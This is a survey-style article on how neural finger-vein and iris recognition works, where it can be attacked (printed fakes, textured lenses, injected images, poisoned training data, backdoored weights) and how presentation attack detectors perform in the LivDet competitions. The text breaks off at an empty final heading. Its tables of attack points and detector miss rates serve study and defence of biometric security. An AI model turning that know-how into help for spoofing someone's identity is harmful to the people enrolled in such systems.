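# Attacks on neural finger-vein and iris recognition, and the defences that protect the models

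## How neural finger-vein and iris recognition works, and where it can be attacked

Finger-vein and iris recognition identify people from infrared images. Finger-vein systems use the network of blood vessels under the skin of a finger, and iris systems use the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil. Japanese banks identify customers at cash machines by their finger veins. India's national identity programme, Aadhaar, holds records of more than 1.2 billion pairs of irises, according to *Deep Learning for Iris Recognition* (Nguyen, Proença and Alonso-Fernandez, 2022).

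In both finger-vein and iris recognition, neural networks now do part of the work once done by hand-designed filters. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts using example images. Neural networks work better than fixed filters on poor images and in changing conditions. They also create new openings for attackers. Someone who knows the network or can imitate it can calculate an image that will produce a wrong result, and someone who gains access to the weights or the training images can change what the network does.

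### From the sensor to the cropped image

During enrolment, the system photographs a person's finger or eye, reduces the image to a compact description called a template, and stores it under the person's name. When someone later presents a finger or eye, the system computes a new description. In verification, the person claims an identity and the system compares the new description only with that identity's template, whereas in identification the person makes no claim and the system compares it with every template it holds.

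Finger-vein sensors typically shine near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red, through the finger to a camera. Haemoglobin in the blood absorbs this light, so the veins appear as dark lines on a brighter background (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Neural Networks for Finger Vein Recognition*). The surrounding tissue scatters the light and blurs the edges of the veins. *Deep Learning Techniques for Hand Vein Biometrics* (Hemis, Kheddar and colleagues, 2024) lists the set-up of the capture device, ambient light, dust, humidity and a misplaced finger among the things that degrade the image. Iris cameras also use near-infrared light, but they record its reflection from the eye. This light is used partly because the pigment melanin absorbs less of it than of visible light, which brings out the texture of dark eyes. It is also barely perceptible, so the pupil does not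 contract.

A vein image holds a few branching lines, whose position shifts whenever the finger rolls or bends. An iris image holds dense, fine texture between two nearly circular boundaries, which give the software a fixed frame. An outsider can also record an iris more easily, because iris cameras can work from tens of metres away, whereas finger veins lie under the skin and leave no print on a glass. An attacker can still get a vein pattern from a copied database or an intercepted image, so Yin and colleagues' description of finger veins as "virtually impossible to be stolen" holds at most for covert photography. Some attacks do not need the victim's pattern at all.

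Software next isolates the useful part of the image. For a finger, it finds the outline, cuts out a rectangle and rescales it. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (Pilarek, Musiałek and Górska, 2026) rescales its vein images to 224 × 224 pixels. For an eye, this step is called segmentation. The software finds where the iris meets the pupil and the white of the eye, and marks the iris pixels hidden by eyelids, lashes or reflections. It then unwraps the ring into a rectangle whose horizontal axis is the angle around the pupil and whose vertical axis is the relative distance from it. The rectangle stays the same size whether the pupil is wide or narrow, and a tilt of the head becomes a sideways shift. Neural networks now do much of this segmentation. Some researchers regard segmentation as the main source of recognition errors, and have tried giving the recognition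 network an eye image with little or no segmentation.

### Iris codes and embeddings

The classic description of an iris comes from the computer scientist John Daugman. His algorithm applies Gabor filters, small wave-shaped patterns that respond to stripes of a certain width and direction, to the unwrapped iris, and reduces each response to bits. The result is an iris code of 2,048 bits. To compare two codes the system computes their Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ:

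HD = differing bits / bits compared

The system leaves bits from hidden parts of the iris out of both counts. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits, as random codes would, while two codes from the same eye differ in far fewer. A system that accepts distances up to 0.32, for example, tolerates at most 655 differing bits out of 2,048. Comparing two codes takes so little computation that one processor core can make millions of comparisons a second.

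A neural recogniser replaces the fixed filters with a convolutional neural network, which passes many small learned filters over the image in successive layers. It outputs an embedding, a list of real numbers. Pilarek and colleagues use 512 numbers of 32 bits each, so their embedding takes up 2,048 bytes, eight times the 256 bytes of an iris code.

The size matters less to an attacker than how the numbers are produced. The designer of a Gabor filter knows what each bit records, but a network learns in training what each number in an embedding records, so no one can easily tell by inspection whether it also reacts to something it should ignore. The embedding also changes smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker with access to the weights can calculate how to alter each pixel to move the embedding in a chosen direction. Rounding to bits interrupts that calculation for an iris code, although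 an attacker can work with the filter responses before the rounding.

Embeddings have not replaced iris codes, which the iris survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes as still dominant. Most of the more accurate methods need several images of each person and run too slowly for very large databases. A "neural" iris system may therefore use a network for segmentation and then an ordinary iris code. Finger-vein systems can also combine hand-designed and neural steps. For *Analysis of Master Vein Attacks on Finger Vein Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022) built test systems in which a hand-designed method traces the vein lines and a network then turns the tracing into an embedding. An attack that works on one of these arrangements may not work on another.

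### How training shapes the embedding

Developers usually train the network to classify images. Suppose they have several images of each of 500 fingers. They give the network a last layer that holds one direction in the embedding space for each finger. For every training image, they measure the angle between the image's embedding and each of the 500 directions, then adjust the weights so that the angle to the correct finger's direction shrinks relative to the others.

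Many recognisers, including those in the master-vein experiments of Nguyen, Le and colleagues, use a stricter version, the additive angular margin loss. A loss is the number that training drives down. Let θ be the angle to the right finger, θⱼ the angle to another finger j, m the margin and s a fixed scale factor. Then

A = exp(s · cos(θ + m))

loss = −log( A / (A + Σⱼ exp(s · cos θⱼ)) )

where the sum runs over all the other fingers. Take an embedding that lies 40° from the right direction and 60° from the nearest wrong one. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.50, so a plain classifier would already pick the right finger. With a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29°, the procedure treats the right finger as if it lay at 69°, where the cosine is only 0.36. That is less than 0.50, so the loss stays high and the weights go on changing, until images of one finger sit close together with a gap around them.

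The developers then discard the last layer, because its labels cover only the 500 fingers used in training and future customers are not among them. The remaining network still places images of the same finger close together and images of different fingers further apart, even for fingers it has never processed, so a new customer can enrol without any retraining. Pilarek and colleagues produce a similar embedding with the triplet loss, which takes two images of one finger and one image of another, and penalises the network unless the matching pair is closer together than the non-matching pair by at least 0.3.

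The simplest attacks use standard methods of fooling a classifier, which push an image towards a chosen label. These methods are harder to apply to a deployed vein recogniser, because it uses distances instead of labels. Nguyen, Le and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking a network in its training configuration, which still has labels.

### Comparison and threshold

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings a and b of n numbers each,

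cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The value runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match, the reverse of the Hamming distance.

Suppose a simplified template is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. On the next visit the same finger gives (1, 2, 2), also of length 3. The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. A stranger's finger gives (2, −2, 1), again of length 3. The products add up to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the cosine is 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.50, the system accepts the customer and rejects the stranger. But if the stranger can raise the middle number from −2 to −1.5, the cosine rises to 0.56 and the system accepts. An impostor only has to reach the threshold, which is much easier than reproducing the template.

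To identify a person, Pilarek and colleagues' system averages each finger's enrolment embeddings into one template, then finds the template with the highest cosine similarity to the new scan's embedding. It returns that template's identity if the similarity reaches the threshold and otherwise rejects the person as unknown.

### Error rates

Two images of the same finger never give exactly the same embedding, and images of different fingers sometimes give similar ones. Any threshold therefore produces two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that the system rejects.

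Suppose that genuine comparisons score 0.70 on average and comparisons between different people 0.20, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The error rates at five thresholds are then:

| Threshold | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.28% | 0.13% |
| 0.45 | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 0.50 | 0.13% | 2.28% |
| 0.55 | 0.02% | 6.68% |
| 0.57 | 0.01% | 9.68% |

Moving the threshold from 0.45 to 0.57 cuts false acceptances by a factor of nearly sixty, but almost one genuine attempt in ten then fails. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, here 0.62%. It is convenient for ranking recognisers, but few banks would operate at that threshold. Researchers therefore also report true acceptance at a fixed FAR, which is the share of genuine attempts that succeed when the threshold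 is set to give that FAR. In this example, true acceptance is about 90% at a FAR of 0.01%.

Identification increases the risk of a false match because each template the system checks is another chance for one. If the comparisons are independent, a stranger whose finger the system compares with 1,000 templates at the 0.50 threshold has roughly a 75% chance of matching at least one.

A low FAR is also weaker evidence of security than it looks, because testers measure it by pairing images of people who are not trying to deceive anyone. *Biometrics 101*, an IBM research report (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002), separates these passive false acceptances from active ones, in which someone imitates an enrolled person. It also notes that the average hides differences between people. Using terms from speaker recognition, it calls enrolled people who are easy to imitate "lambs" and people who are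 good at imitating others "wolves". An attacker who imitates a lamb is much more likely to be accepted than the published FAR suggests.

### The image collections behind the results

Error rates depend heavily on the images. Pilarek and colleagues report an EER of 1.57% on MMCBNU_6000 (600 fingers) and 31.54% on UTFVP (360 fingers). They attribute the gap mainly to UTFVP's small size of 1,440 images. Size can't fully explain it, because the same design reached 4.94% on a wrist-vein set of 1,920 images and 13.35% on a back-of-the-hand set of 1,782. A high attack success rate means little if the recogniser already makes many errors without an attack.

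Research on attacks and defences often uses four image collections. SDUMLA-HMT, from Shandong University in China, covers several biometric traits of 106 people, including six images of each of six fingers. FV-USM, from Universiti Sains Malaysia, covers four fingers of each of 123 people in two recording sessions, so researchers can compare images taken at different times. VERA, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, has finger-vein images of 110 people and images of printed fakes, which makes it a standard test for fake detection. The LivDet-Iris sets, from a series of competitions that began in 2013, contain images of real eyes and of fakes such as printed irises and patterned contact lenses.

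### Where an attacker can get in

The usual list of weak points in a biometric system goes back to *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (2001), by Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle of IBM, which used fingerprints as its example. Two of its eight points are the store of templates and the link between that store and the matcher. Bolle and colleagues extended the list to eleven points a year later, and Nguyen, Le and colleagues adapted it for finger veins. Neural networks add two targets that the 2001 list predates, the training data and the weights.

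| Point of attack | What the attacker does | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Shows a fake or altered finger or eye | Physical presence at the sensor |
| Captured image | Replays an old image or injects a computed one | The cable, driver or network link behind the sensor |
| Feature extractor | Substitutes a program that outputs features of the attacker's choice | The right to install or alter software |
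| Extracted features | Swaps the embedding or iris code on its way to the matcher | The memory or link between extractor and matcher, and knowledge of the data format |
| Template store | Copies, replaces or adds templates, or alters one on its way to the matcher | The database, smart card or link, or an accomplice at enrolment |
| Matcher | Forces a high or low score | The right to alter the matching software |
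| Decision | Turns a rejection into an acceptance, or lowers the threshold | The link to the application, or an administrator's account |
| Training data | Plants images or false labels | A way to contribute to the data before training |
| Weights | Alters the trained numbers, or supplies a network with altered ones | The model file or memory, or a place in the supply chain |

The sensor is the only part of the system exposed to anyone who can walk up to the machine. Manufacturers protect it with presentation attack detection (PAD), software or hardware that checks whether a real, living finger or eye is in front of the sensor. An attacker who inserts images after the sensor avoids some of those checks and controls every pixel exactly, whereas a physical fake has to work despite the effects of the optics and lighting on its image.

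An attack that works at one point in the system may therefore not work at another. Nguyen, Le and colleagues injected clear vein tracings between the feature extractor and the matcher. They argue that an attacker could in theory turn such a tracing into a raw image, or even a physical object, and so move the attack to the sensor. That step adds its own difficulties, and they also assumed that the target had no fake detector or image-quality check.

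An attacker can tamper with the training data or the weights without touching the running system. Training a large network takes millions of images, far more than most iris collections hold, so researchers often start from a network that someone else trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Pilarek and colleagues do the same for veins. Whoever distributes the starting network has access to the weights before the developers do and could try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates.

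### What the attacker wants and knows

Impersonation means being accepted as somebody else. In verification the attacker has to match one particular person, but in identification matching any enrolled person may be enough. Evasion means not being recognised as oneself. It is useful where recognition has unwelcome consequences, such as at a border with a list of wanted people or in a benefits programme that checks for people who have enrolled twice. In the example above, an impersonator has to raise the cosine from 0.44 to above 0.50, while an evader has to lower it from 0.89 to below 0.50. The evader can move the embedding in almost any direction, whereas the impersonator has to move it towards one template, so a success rate for evasion cannot be used as a success rate for impersonation.

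The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's structure and weights and can calculate directly how each pixel affects the score. This is the most favourable setting for making adversarial examples, which are images altered by computation, usually slightly, to make a network give the wrong answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the model. Some black-box attackers can submit images and read the score, which lets them improve an image step by step, while others learn only whether the system accepted or refused. An attacker who cannot query the target at all has to train or obtain a surrogate model, attack that, and hope that the same images also fool the real system. The number of attempts can also decide the outcome. Bolle and colleagues warn that a remote, unattended service may give an attacker time for many tries before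 anyone notices, while a cash machine that blocks the card after three failures allows almost no trial and error.

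## Physical fakes shown to the sensor, and the software that detects them

A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead a biometric system by showing its sensor a fake or altered finger or eye. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Das, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) lists three motives: impersonation, evasion (also called concealment), and enrolling under an identity that belongs to nobody. Concealment works with a much cruder object than impersonation does, because the attacker only has to cover or distort their own pattern.

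### The fakes that researchers test

Finger-vein researchers work mostly with printed copies of vein images. *Spoof Detection for Finger-Vein Recognition System Using NIR Camera* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who steals a vein image and places a print of it on a real finger during the scan. According to *A Finger Vein Liveness Detection System Based on Multi-Scale Spatial-Temporal Map* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), vein images could be stolen with home-made equipment that records veins without permission, or with a commercial technique that extracts hand-vein patterns under visible light.

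Iris researchers test a wider range of objects. What each one is good for depends mainly on whose pattern it carries.

| Fake | Pattern that the camera records | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Printed vein image | The victim's veins | Impersonation |
| Printed iris | The photographed person's iris | Impersonation |
| Iris on a screen | The photographed person's iris | Impersonation |
| Textured contact lens | The lens maker's design, over the wearer's own iris | Concealment, or an invented identity |
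| Doll's eye or glass eye | The maker's design | Concealment, or an invented identity |
| Post-mortem eye | The dead person's iris | Impersonation of the dead person |

Test sets also contain combinations, such as a printed eye with a contact lens on top, and some include living eyes with a disease. People with such eyes are honest users, so flagging them is a mistake in everyday use, even when a study counts it as a success.

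A fake that gets past the detector doesn't necessarily match an enrolled person. Every printout in the first LivDet-Iris competition, in 2013, had already fooled a commercial iris recognition system, according to Czajka and Bowyer (2018) in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition*. But a doll's eye in a later test set may never have matched anyone, and it doesn't need to if the attacker only wants to conceal their identity.

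### How often recognisers accept vein fakes

Researchers measure a recogniser's vulnerability by switching off any fake detection, enrolling real fingers, setting the threshold as they would for honest users, and presenting fakes of the enrolled fingers. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR, called IAPMR in older papers) is the share of these fakes that the recogniser accepts as the person they imitate. The VERA collection suits this test because it has a fake of each of its 440 real images. If a recogniser accepted 330 of the 440 fakes, its IAPAR would be 75%.

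The same recogniser could have a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, because that rate doesn't count copies of the victim's own veins. Better recognition offers little protection against such copies, because developers train the network to match a person's pattern despite blur, noise and changes in lighting. A printed copy is in many ways a blurred and noisy image of the same pattern.

In early experiments by Tome and colleagues, simulated attacks deceived existing hand-vein recognition systems at a rate that Chen and colleagues call notably high. Schuiki and colleagues later tested several recognition methods, including a convolutional neural network, on public finger-vein fakes and on a private set of images from the back of the hand. Hemanth and Thomas (2024) report in *A Review on Vascular Biometrics for Finger Vein Authentication System* that the neural network and local binary patterns,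 a texture method that compares each pixel with its neighbours, were typically vulnerable to two collections of fakes, IDIAP and SCUT, but not to a third, PLUS. They also report that a method that matches small distinctive patches of the image was highly resistant to the PLUS fakes.

How well a neural recogniser resisted fakes therefore depended heavily on how the fakes were made. Hemanth and Thomas give no acceptance rates, so their summary does not show how large the differences were. Schuiki and colleagues also proposed detecting fakes by combining the scores of several recognisers.

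### How software detects a fake

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is a classification problem with two answers, genuine or fake. In the finger-vein system of Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, the detector comes first and passes an image to the recogniser only if it finds no fake. It works in five steps:

1. The software cuts out the part of the image that contains veins, rescales it to a rectangle and evens out the brightness.
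2. A convolutional neural network turns the rectangle into more than 4,000 numbers, called features.
3. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, replaces these with a much smaller set of combinations that keeps most of the variation between images.
4. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, gives the image a score.
5. The system compares the score with a threshold and accepts or rejects the presentation.

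Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues started from AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks pretrained on ImageNet, and replaced the 1,000-output last layer with a two-output one. They also built versions for the elongated shape of a finger. One takes 87 × 151 pixels instead of the usual 227 × 227, about a quarter as many. They report better detection than earlier hand-designed methods on both their own collection of fakes and Idiap's.

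Detectors use three main kinds of cue. The first is texture. A printer always lays down its marks in a certain direction, which leaves faint regular patterns in the fake. Chen and colleagues describe a 2015 method by the GRIP-PRIAMUS team that looks for these patterns with a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into stripes of different widths and directions. An unusual amount of energy in one direction suggests a print. Another early method described the local texture of the whole image and of the vein region, and passed both descriptions to a support vector machine.

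Texture checks need only one ordinary image, so a manufacturer can add them to existing sensors through software. But they depend on flaws in the fake. Hemanth and Thomas make this criticism of a method that separates an image into structure and noise. They think it suits cases where real and forged images differ a lot.

Another cue is how the material responds to light. Skin reflects some infrared wavelengths differently from paper, plastic or silicone, so a sensor that records several wavelengths can compare the reflections. The available evidence comes from fingerprints. Hemanth and Thomas describe a detector that needs a special short-wave infrared camera and reached an equal error rate of 1.35% on more than 4,700 samples, even on previously unseen attacks. For irises, hardware can also measure whether the pupil changes size when the light level changes.

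The third cue is change over time. Blood flow makes a vein expand and contract slightly, so the amount of light it absorbs also varies a little. An early method compared the size of the vein pattern in successive images. Chen and colleagues measure brightness instead. Their camera films the finger for 1.5 seconds at 120 frames a second, which gives 180 frames and covers two heartbeats at a pulse of 80 beats a minute.

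The difficulty is that random noise in each pixel is larger than the pulse. Chen and colleagues therefore trace the veins, select small blocks along their edges and average the brightness within each block. If the noise in different pixels is independent, then

noise of the average = noise of one pixel / √n

where n is the number of pixels in the block. Suppose the noise is 4 grey levels per pixel and the pulse changes the brightness by 0.5. In a single pixel the pulse is invisible, but averaging over 400 pixels cuts the noise to 0.2. The software then arranges the averages in a map that shows how each block changes from frame to frame. A network that combines convolution with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of an image to each other, classifies the map as living or fake.

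This detector reached 99.63% accuracy on videos that Chen and colleagues collected themselves. It is hard to tell from this figure how well the detector would work at a cash machine, because the figure combines missed fakes and rejected customers and comes from one laboratory's fakes. They also assume that no fluid flows through a fake, but a print on a living finger has pulsing blood behind it.

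### Counting the errors

The ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard defines separate rates for a detector's two kinds of error. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of a given type that the detector classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as fakes.

Suppose testers show a detector 2,000 genuine eyes, 400 printouts and 100 textured lenses. It rejects 30 of the genuine eyes, and lets through 20 printouts and 40 lenses:

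- BPCER = 30 / 2,000 = 1.5%
- APCER for printouts = 20 / 400 = 5%
- APCER for lenses = 40 / 100 = 40%

The detector's two APCERs can be combined into one number in several ways. The standard recommends reporting the higher rate, 40%, when testing a complete system. This makes sense for security because an attacker can choose the lens. Pooling all the fakes gives 60 out of 500, or 12%, while giving each type equal weight gives 22.5%.

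As in recognition, both error rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often fix the BPCER at 1% and compare APCERs. A detector that rejected everything would have a perfect APCER of zero. The BPCER also adds to the recogniser's false rejections. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.50, the recogniser rejected 2.28% of genuine attempts. With this detector in front of it, about 3.7% would fail if their errors were independent.

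### The LivDet-Iris competitions

In the LivDet-Iris competitions, teams test their detectors on images not used in training. Das and colleagues, who organised the 2020 edition, summarise the first four competitions. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2023) reports on the fifth, which had two winners.

| Edition | Fakes in the test | Teams | APCER of best entry | BPCER of best entry |
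|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Printouts, textured lenses | 3 | 5.7% | 28.6% |
| 2015 | Printouts, textured lenses | 4 | 5.48% | 1.68% |
| 2017 | Printouts, textured lenses | 3 | 14.71% | 3.36% |
| 2020 | Five types | 3 | 59.10% | 0.46% |
| 2023, pooled fakes | Eight types | 3 | 39.22% | 35.40% |
| 2023, types weighted equally | Eight types | 3 | 44.16% | 0.14% |

The sources disagree about the 2013 error rates. Czajka and Bowyer give a best APCER of 9.98% and a best BPCER of 12.18%, so the apparent progress by 2015 depends partly on the source used. They also report that textured lenses were harder to detect than printouts in the first competition, and the same difference appears in 2020.

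Each test in the table was different, so the results do not show that detectors got worse. In 2013 the teams knew the properties of the fakes. In 2015 the organisers reserved some lens brands for the test, and in 2017 they used more kinds of sensor. A 2014 contest for mobile devices used only printouts as fakes, and the best entry's two error rates averaged 0.25%.

#### 2020: five types and no official training set

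The 2020 test contained 5,331 genuine images and 7,101 fakes. The organisers added screens, artificial eyes and post-mortem eyes to the usual printouts and lenses. Teams had to find their own training data. Fourteen teams registered, but three submitted a detector. The winners came from the Universidad de Santiago and the company TOC Biometrics in Chile, with Germany's Fraunhofer IGD close behind. Outside the competition, the organisers also tested their own detectors and some from Michigan State University.

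| Fake | Images | Missed by winner | Missed by Fraunhofer IGD | Missed by Michigan State's second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed eyes | 1,049 | 23.64% | 14.87% | 2.38% |
| Textured lenses | 4,336 | 66.01% | 72.80% | 3.85% |
| Screen | 81 | 9.87% | 53.08% | 1.23% |
| Artificial eyes and combinations | 541 | 25.69% | 19.04% | 0.18% |
| Post-mortem eyes | 1,094 | 86.10% | 0% | 0.18% |
| All fakes | 7,101 | 59.10% | 48.68% | 2.76% |

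The winner's APCER, the share of fakes it accepted, was 59.10%. This mostly reflects its performance on contact lenses, which made up 61% of the fakes. The detector missed two thirds of these lenses, although its developers had trained part of it specifically to find them. It won because the ranking averaged APCER with BPCER, the share of genuine eyes rejected, and its BPCER was only 0.46%, against 11.59% for Fraunhofer IGD.

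Michigan State's detector shows how much the training data can contribute. The university trained it on 19,453 genuine images and on examples of all five types of fake. Its 1,200 post-mortem training images came from the same Warsaw collection as those in the test. The university declared that it had not trained on any test images, but a detector trained on images from the same collection has an easier task than one trained without such images.

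A detector can miss fakes even of a type it was trained on. The University of Notre Dame trained its detector only on genuine eyes and textured contact lenses, yet the detector missed half of the lenses in the test. Das and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the detector, which relied on hand-designed texture features, performed poorly on unknown brands and patterns.

#### 2023: two ways to win

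The eight types of fake in 2023 were printed eyes, textured lenses on real eyes, textured lenses on printed eyes, plastic domes on printed eyes, doll's eyes, doll's eyes with textured lenses, eyes on an e-ink screen, and synthetic irises. The synthetic irises came from StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, programs trained on photographs to generate new ones. Tinsley and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would more likely inject such images behind the sensor than show them to it.

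Synthetic images made up 6,000 of the 6,832 fakes, so they dominate the pooled result. Every competitor detected all the textured lenses on real eyes, but there were only four, so that result means very little. Fraunhofer IGD won on the pooled measure. It missed 3 of the 832 physical fakes and about 45% of the synthetic ones, but rejected more than a third of genuine eyes. The best detector from the Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture won when each type of fake had equal weight. It rejected only 0.14% of genuine eyes, but missed 22.8% of the printouts and about 95% of the synthetic irises.

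The organisers also asked 300 people to classify 50 images each. The participants mistook 30% of the printed eyes and about half of the better synthetic ones for genuine eyes, and 38% of the genuine eyes for fakes. With error rates this high, having a guard watch a monitor is not an obvious remedy.

Tinsley and colleagues trained several standard networks on about 141,000 images that included physical fakes of many types, then trained them again after adding images from the two StyleGAN programs and more genuine eyes. After the first training, a network called DenseNet caught all 832 physical fakes but missed between 88% and 97% of the synthetic irises, depending on their quality. After the second, it missed at most 0.5% of the synthetic irises. Three other network designs changed in the same way. The synthetic irises therefore contained detectable traces that the networks hadn't learned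 to use in the first training.

#### 2025: new lenses, payments and blended irises

The 2025 iris liveness detection competition set out to test how well detectors cope with unknown attacks, whether detectors trained on old contact lenses still recognise new ones, and how detectors respond to irises retouched by generative models, according to the announcement on the International Association for Pattern Recognition's *Competitions* page. *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025), an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that the German company Dermalog won all three software tasks against half a dozen university entries.

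Dermalog's detector was 99.99% accurate on lenses made with modern printing and layering techniques, and the organisers concluded that current methods are good enough for such lenses. This is far better than the 2020 winner, which missed 66%, although the images differ and accuracy is not the same measure as APCER. Two tasks remained difficult. One used printouts, e-book readers and doll's eyes from the payment company PayEye, which had kept its data secret. The other used morphed irises, which blend two people's features. The University of Notre Dame prepared the morphed irises and offers them to other researchers under the Biometrics Database Release Agreement.

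Dermalog was also the only company to submit a complete system, with its own sensor, for testing with real people and physical fakes, which nobody had done in the five earlier editions. In its press release, DERMALOG (2025) says the system identified all genuine users correctly and rejected "nearly all fraudulent attempts", but the company gives no counts.

### Why detectors miss unfamiliar fakes

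A detector is trained on genuine images and certain fakes, and it can learn to use any difference that separates the two groups. If all the fakes are printouts, the dots left by the printer are enough to identify them. A plastic eye has no such dots, and the detector has not been trained to look for smooth plastic, so it may well accept the eye as real.

A detector may also rely on differences that come from the camera rather than the fake. In the 2020 competition, all the post-mortem images came from a handheld IriShield camera, which had taken none of the genuine images, so a detector could score well by reacting to that camera's noise or lighting. One open-source detector's results fit this explanation. It was trained on printouts and lenses but no dead eyes, yet it missed 92% of the printouts and only 6% of the post-mortem eyes. Another possible cause is that the eyes, which had been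 dead for up to 369 hours, looked unusual.

A new camera can also make the detector reject genuine customers, even though the detector and the fakes are unchanged. If the camera's images of genuine eyes are slightly noisier or darker, their scores shift towards the threshold and some cross it.

#### Leaving out one type of fake

In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of unfamiliar fakes by withholding one of seven types of fake or abnormal eye from training at a time. They trained twelve DenseNets for each withheld type, 84 in all, on genuine eyes and the other six types, then tested them on genuine eyes and the withheld type. They set the threshold so that 1% of genuine eyes were rejected.

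They then tried to improve the detector by showing it where people look. In an earlier study, experts and non-experts had examined the iris images while a device tracked their gaze. Dowling and colleagues turned the gaze points into a heat map for each image, and removed isolated points that probably came from involuntary eye movements. During training they added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = classification error + mean squared difference between the network's map and the gaze map

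The network's map marks the parts of the image that contributed most to its decision, so the penalty pushes the network to rely on the places where people looked. The best version used only the first moments of viewing.

Dowling and colleagues also tested three foundation models, large networks that others have trained on huge general image collections. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on their output. The table gives the APCER for the plain DenseNet, the best gaze-trained version, and Meta's foundation model DINOv3 with a small convolutional classifier. The second and third figures are the baseline plus the changes that Dowling and colleagues report.

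| Type left out of training | Plain DenseNet | With gaze maps | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printouts | 55.4% | 19.2% | 85.7% |
| Printouts of eyes with textured lenses | 23.4% | 39.4% | 58.8% |
| Textured lenses | 91.7% | 85.7% | 71.6% |
| Artificial eyes | 98.7% | 63.2% | 92.5% |
| Synthetic irises | 98.3% | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| Post-mortem eyes | 83.2% | 88.7% | 65.4% |
| Diseased eyes | 93.8% | 89.7% | 80.7% |
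| Average | 77.8% | 67.1% | 76.7% |

The plain network did best on printouts of eyes with textured lenses. This fits the explanation above, because the training set still contained ordinary printouts and ordinary lenses. It contained nothing as similar to artificial or synthetic eyes, and the network missed nearly all of them.

Gaze training helped most with printouts and artificial eyes. Its gains were statistically significant for four of the seven types of fake, and none of its losses were. But it still missed two thirds of unfamiliar fakes on average. After allowing for the variation between types, Dowling and colleagues put the average miss rate between 42% and 93%, which includes the plain network's result.

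Hand-drawn maps did not help. Dowling and colleagues suggest that people notice more than they mark, especially when told to highlight five features. In the 2023 competition, hand-drawn maps slightly lowered one network's pooled error, from 43.85% to 42.51%, but raised its error from 27.08% to 29.25% when each type of fake had equal weight.

These results may overstate the problem. The same DenseNet design missed only 0.68% of fakes when Dowling and colleagues trained and tested it on the same types, but that training used 20,000 images. The experiments that left a type out of training used a collection of just 765, because gaze recordings are expensive, so part of the jump from 0.68% to 77.8% may come from the smaller training set. The collection has only 198 genuine eyes, so the 1% threshold depends on at most two images. For diseased eyes, an "error" in this experiment means accepting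 a living person's real eye.

#### Foundation models

Dowling and colleagues found limited evidence that training on a very wide variety of images helps a network detect unfamiliar fakes. DINOv3 did better than the plain DenseNet on five types of fake, but all nine combinations of foundation model and classifier did worse than the DenseNet on both kinds of printout, with error rates 24 to 70 percentage points higher. This is a serious weakness because printouts are among the easiest fakes to make.

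Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the question in *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, using five foundation models and a larger collection of 81,024 infrared images. They used pictures of the whole eye region and examined three changes separately that a deployed detector may face: a new type of fake, a new data set from a different sensor, and a move from infrared to visible light. Their error rates cannot be compared directly with those of Dowling and colleagues because the two studies used different images, models and designs.

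The models often worked well on new data sets from similar sensors, but they did not reliably detect new types of fake, and they performed much worse in visible light. A manufacturer who tests a detector only on another laboratory's images of familiar fakes could therefore overestimate how well it works.

Anand and colleagues suggest that this results from how these models are trained. Much of the training teaches them to give similar outputs for an image and a slightly altered version of it, so that lighting, sensor noise and small changes of texture have little effect. This helps a model recognise a dog in any light. But the signs of a fake are often small changes of texture, and the model may discard them before they reach the classifier.

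Further training might be expected to restore that sensitivity. Anand and colleagues tried low-rank adaptation, which leaves an existing table of weights W in place and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has few columns and A has few rows, so there are far fewer numbers to train. With a 1,024 × 1,024 table of weights and a correction of rank 8, the two small tables hold 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. The adaptation improved some results on new data sets, but it often worsened the failures on new types of fake and in visible light. A likely reason is that the correction fits the model more closely to the fakes in the training set.

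Anand and colleagues then checked whether their set-up had caused the failures. They cropped the images to the iris, retrained the whole network instead of adding a small correction, and reversed the change of light by training on visible-light images and testing on infrared ones, but the failures persisted.

#### Training without fakes

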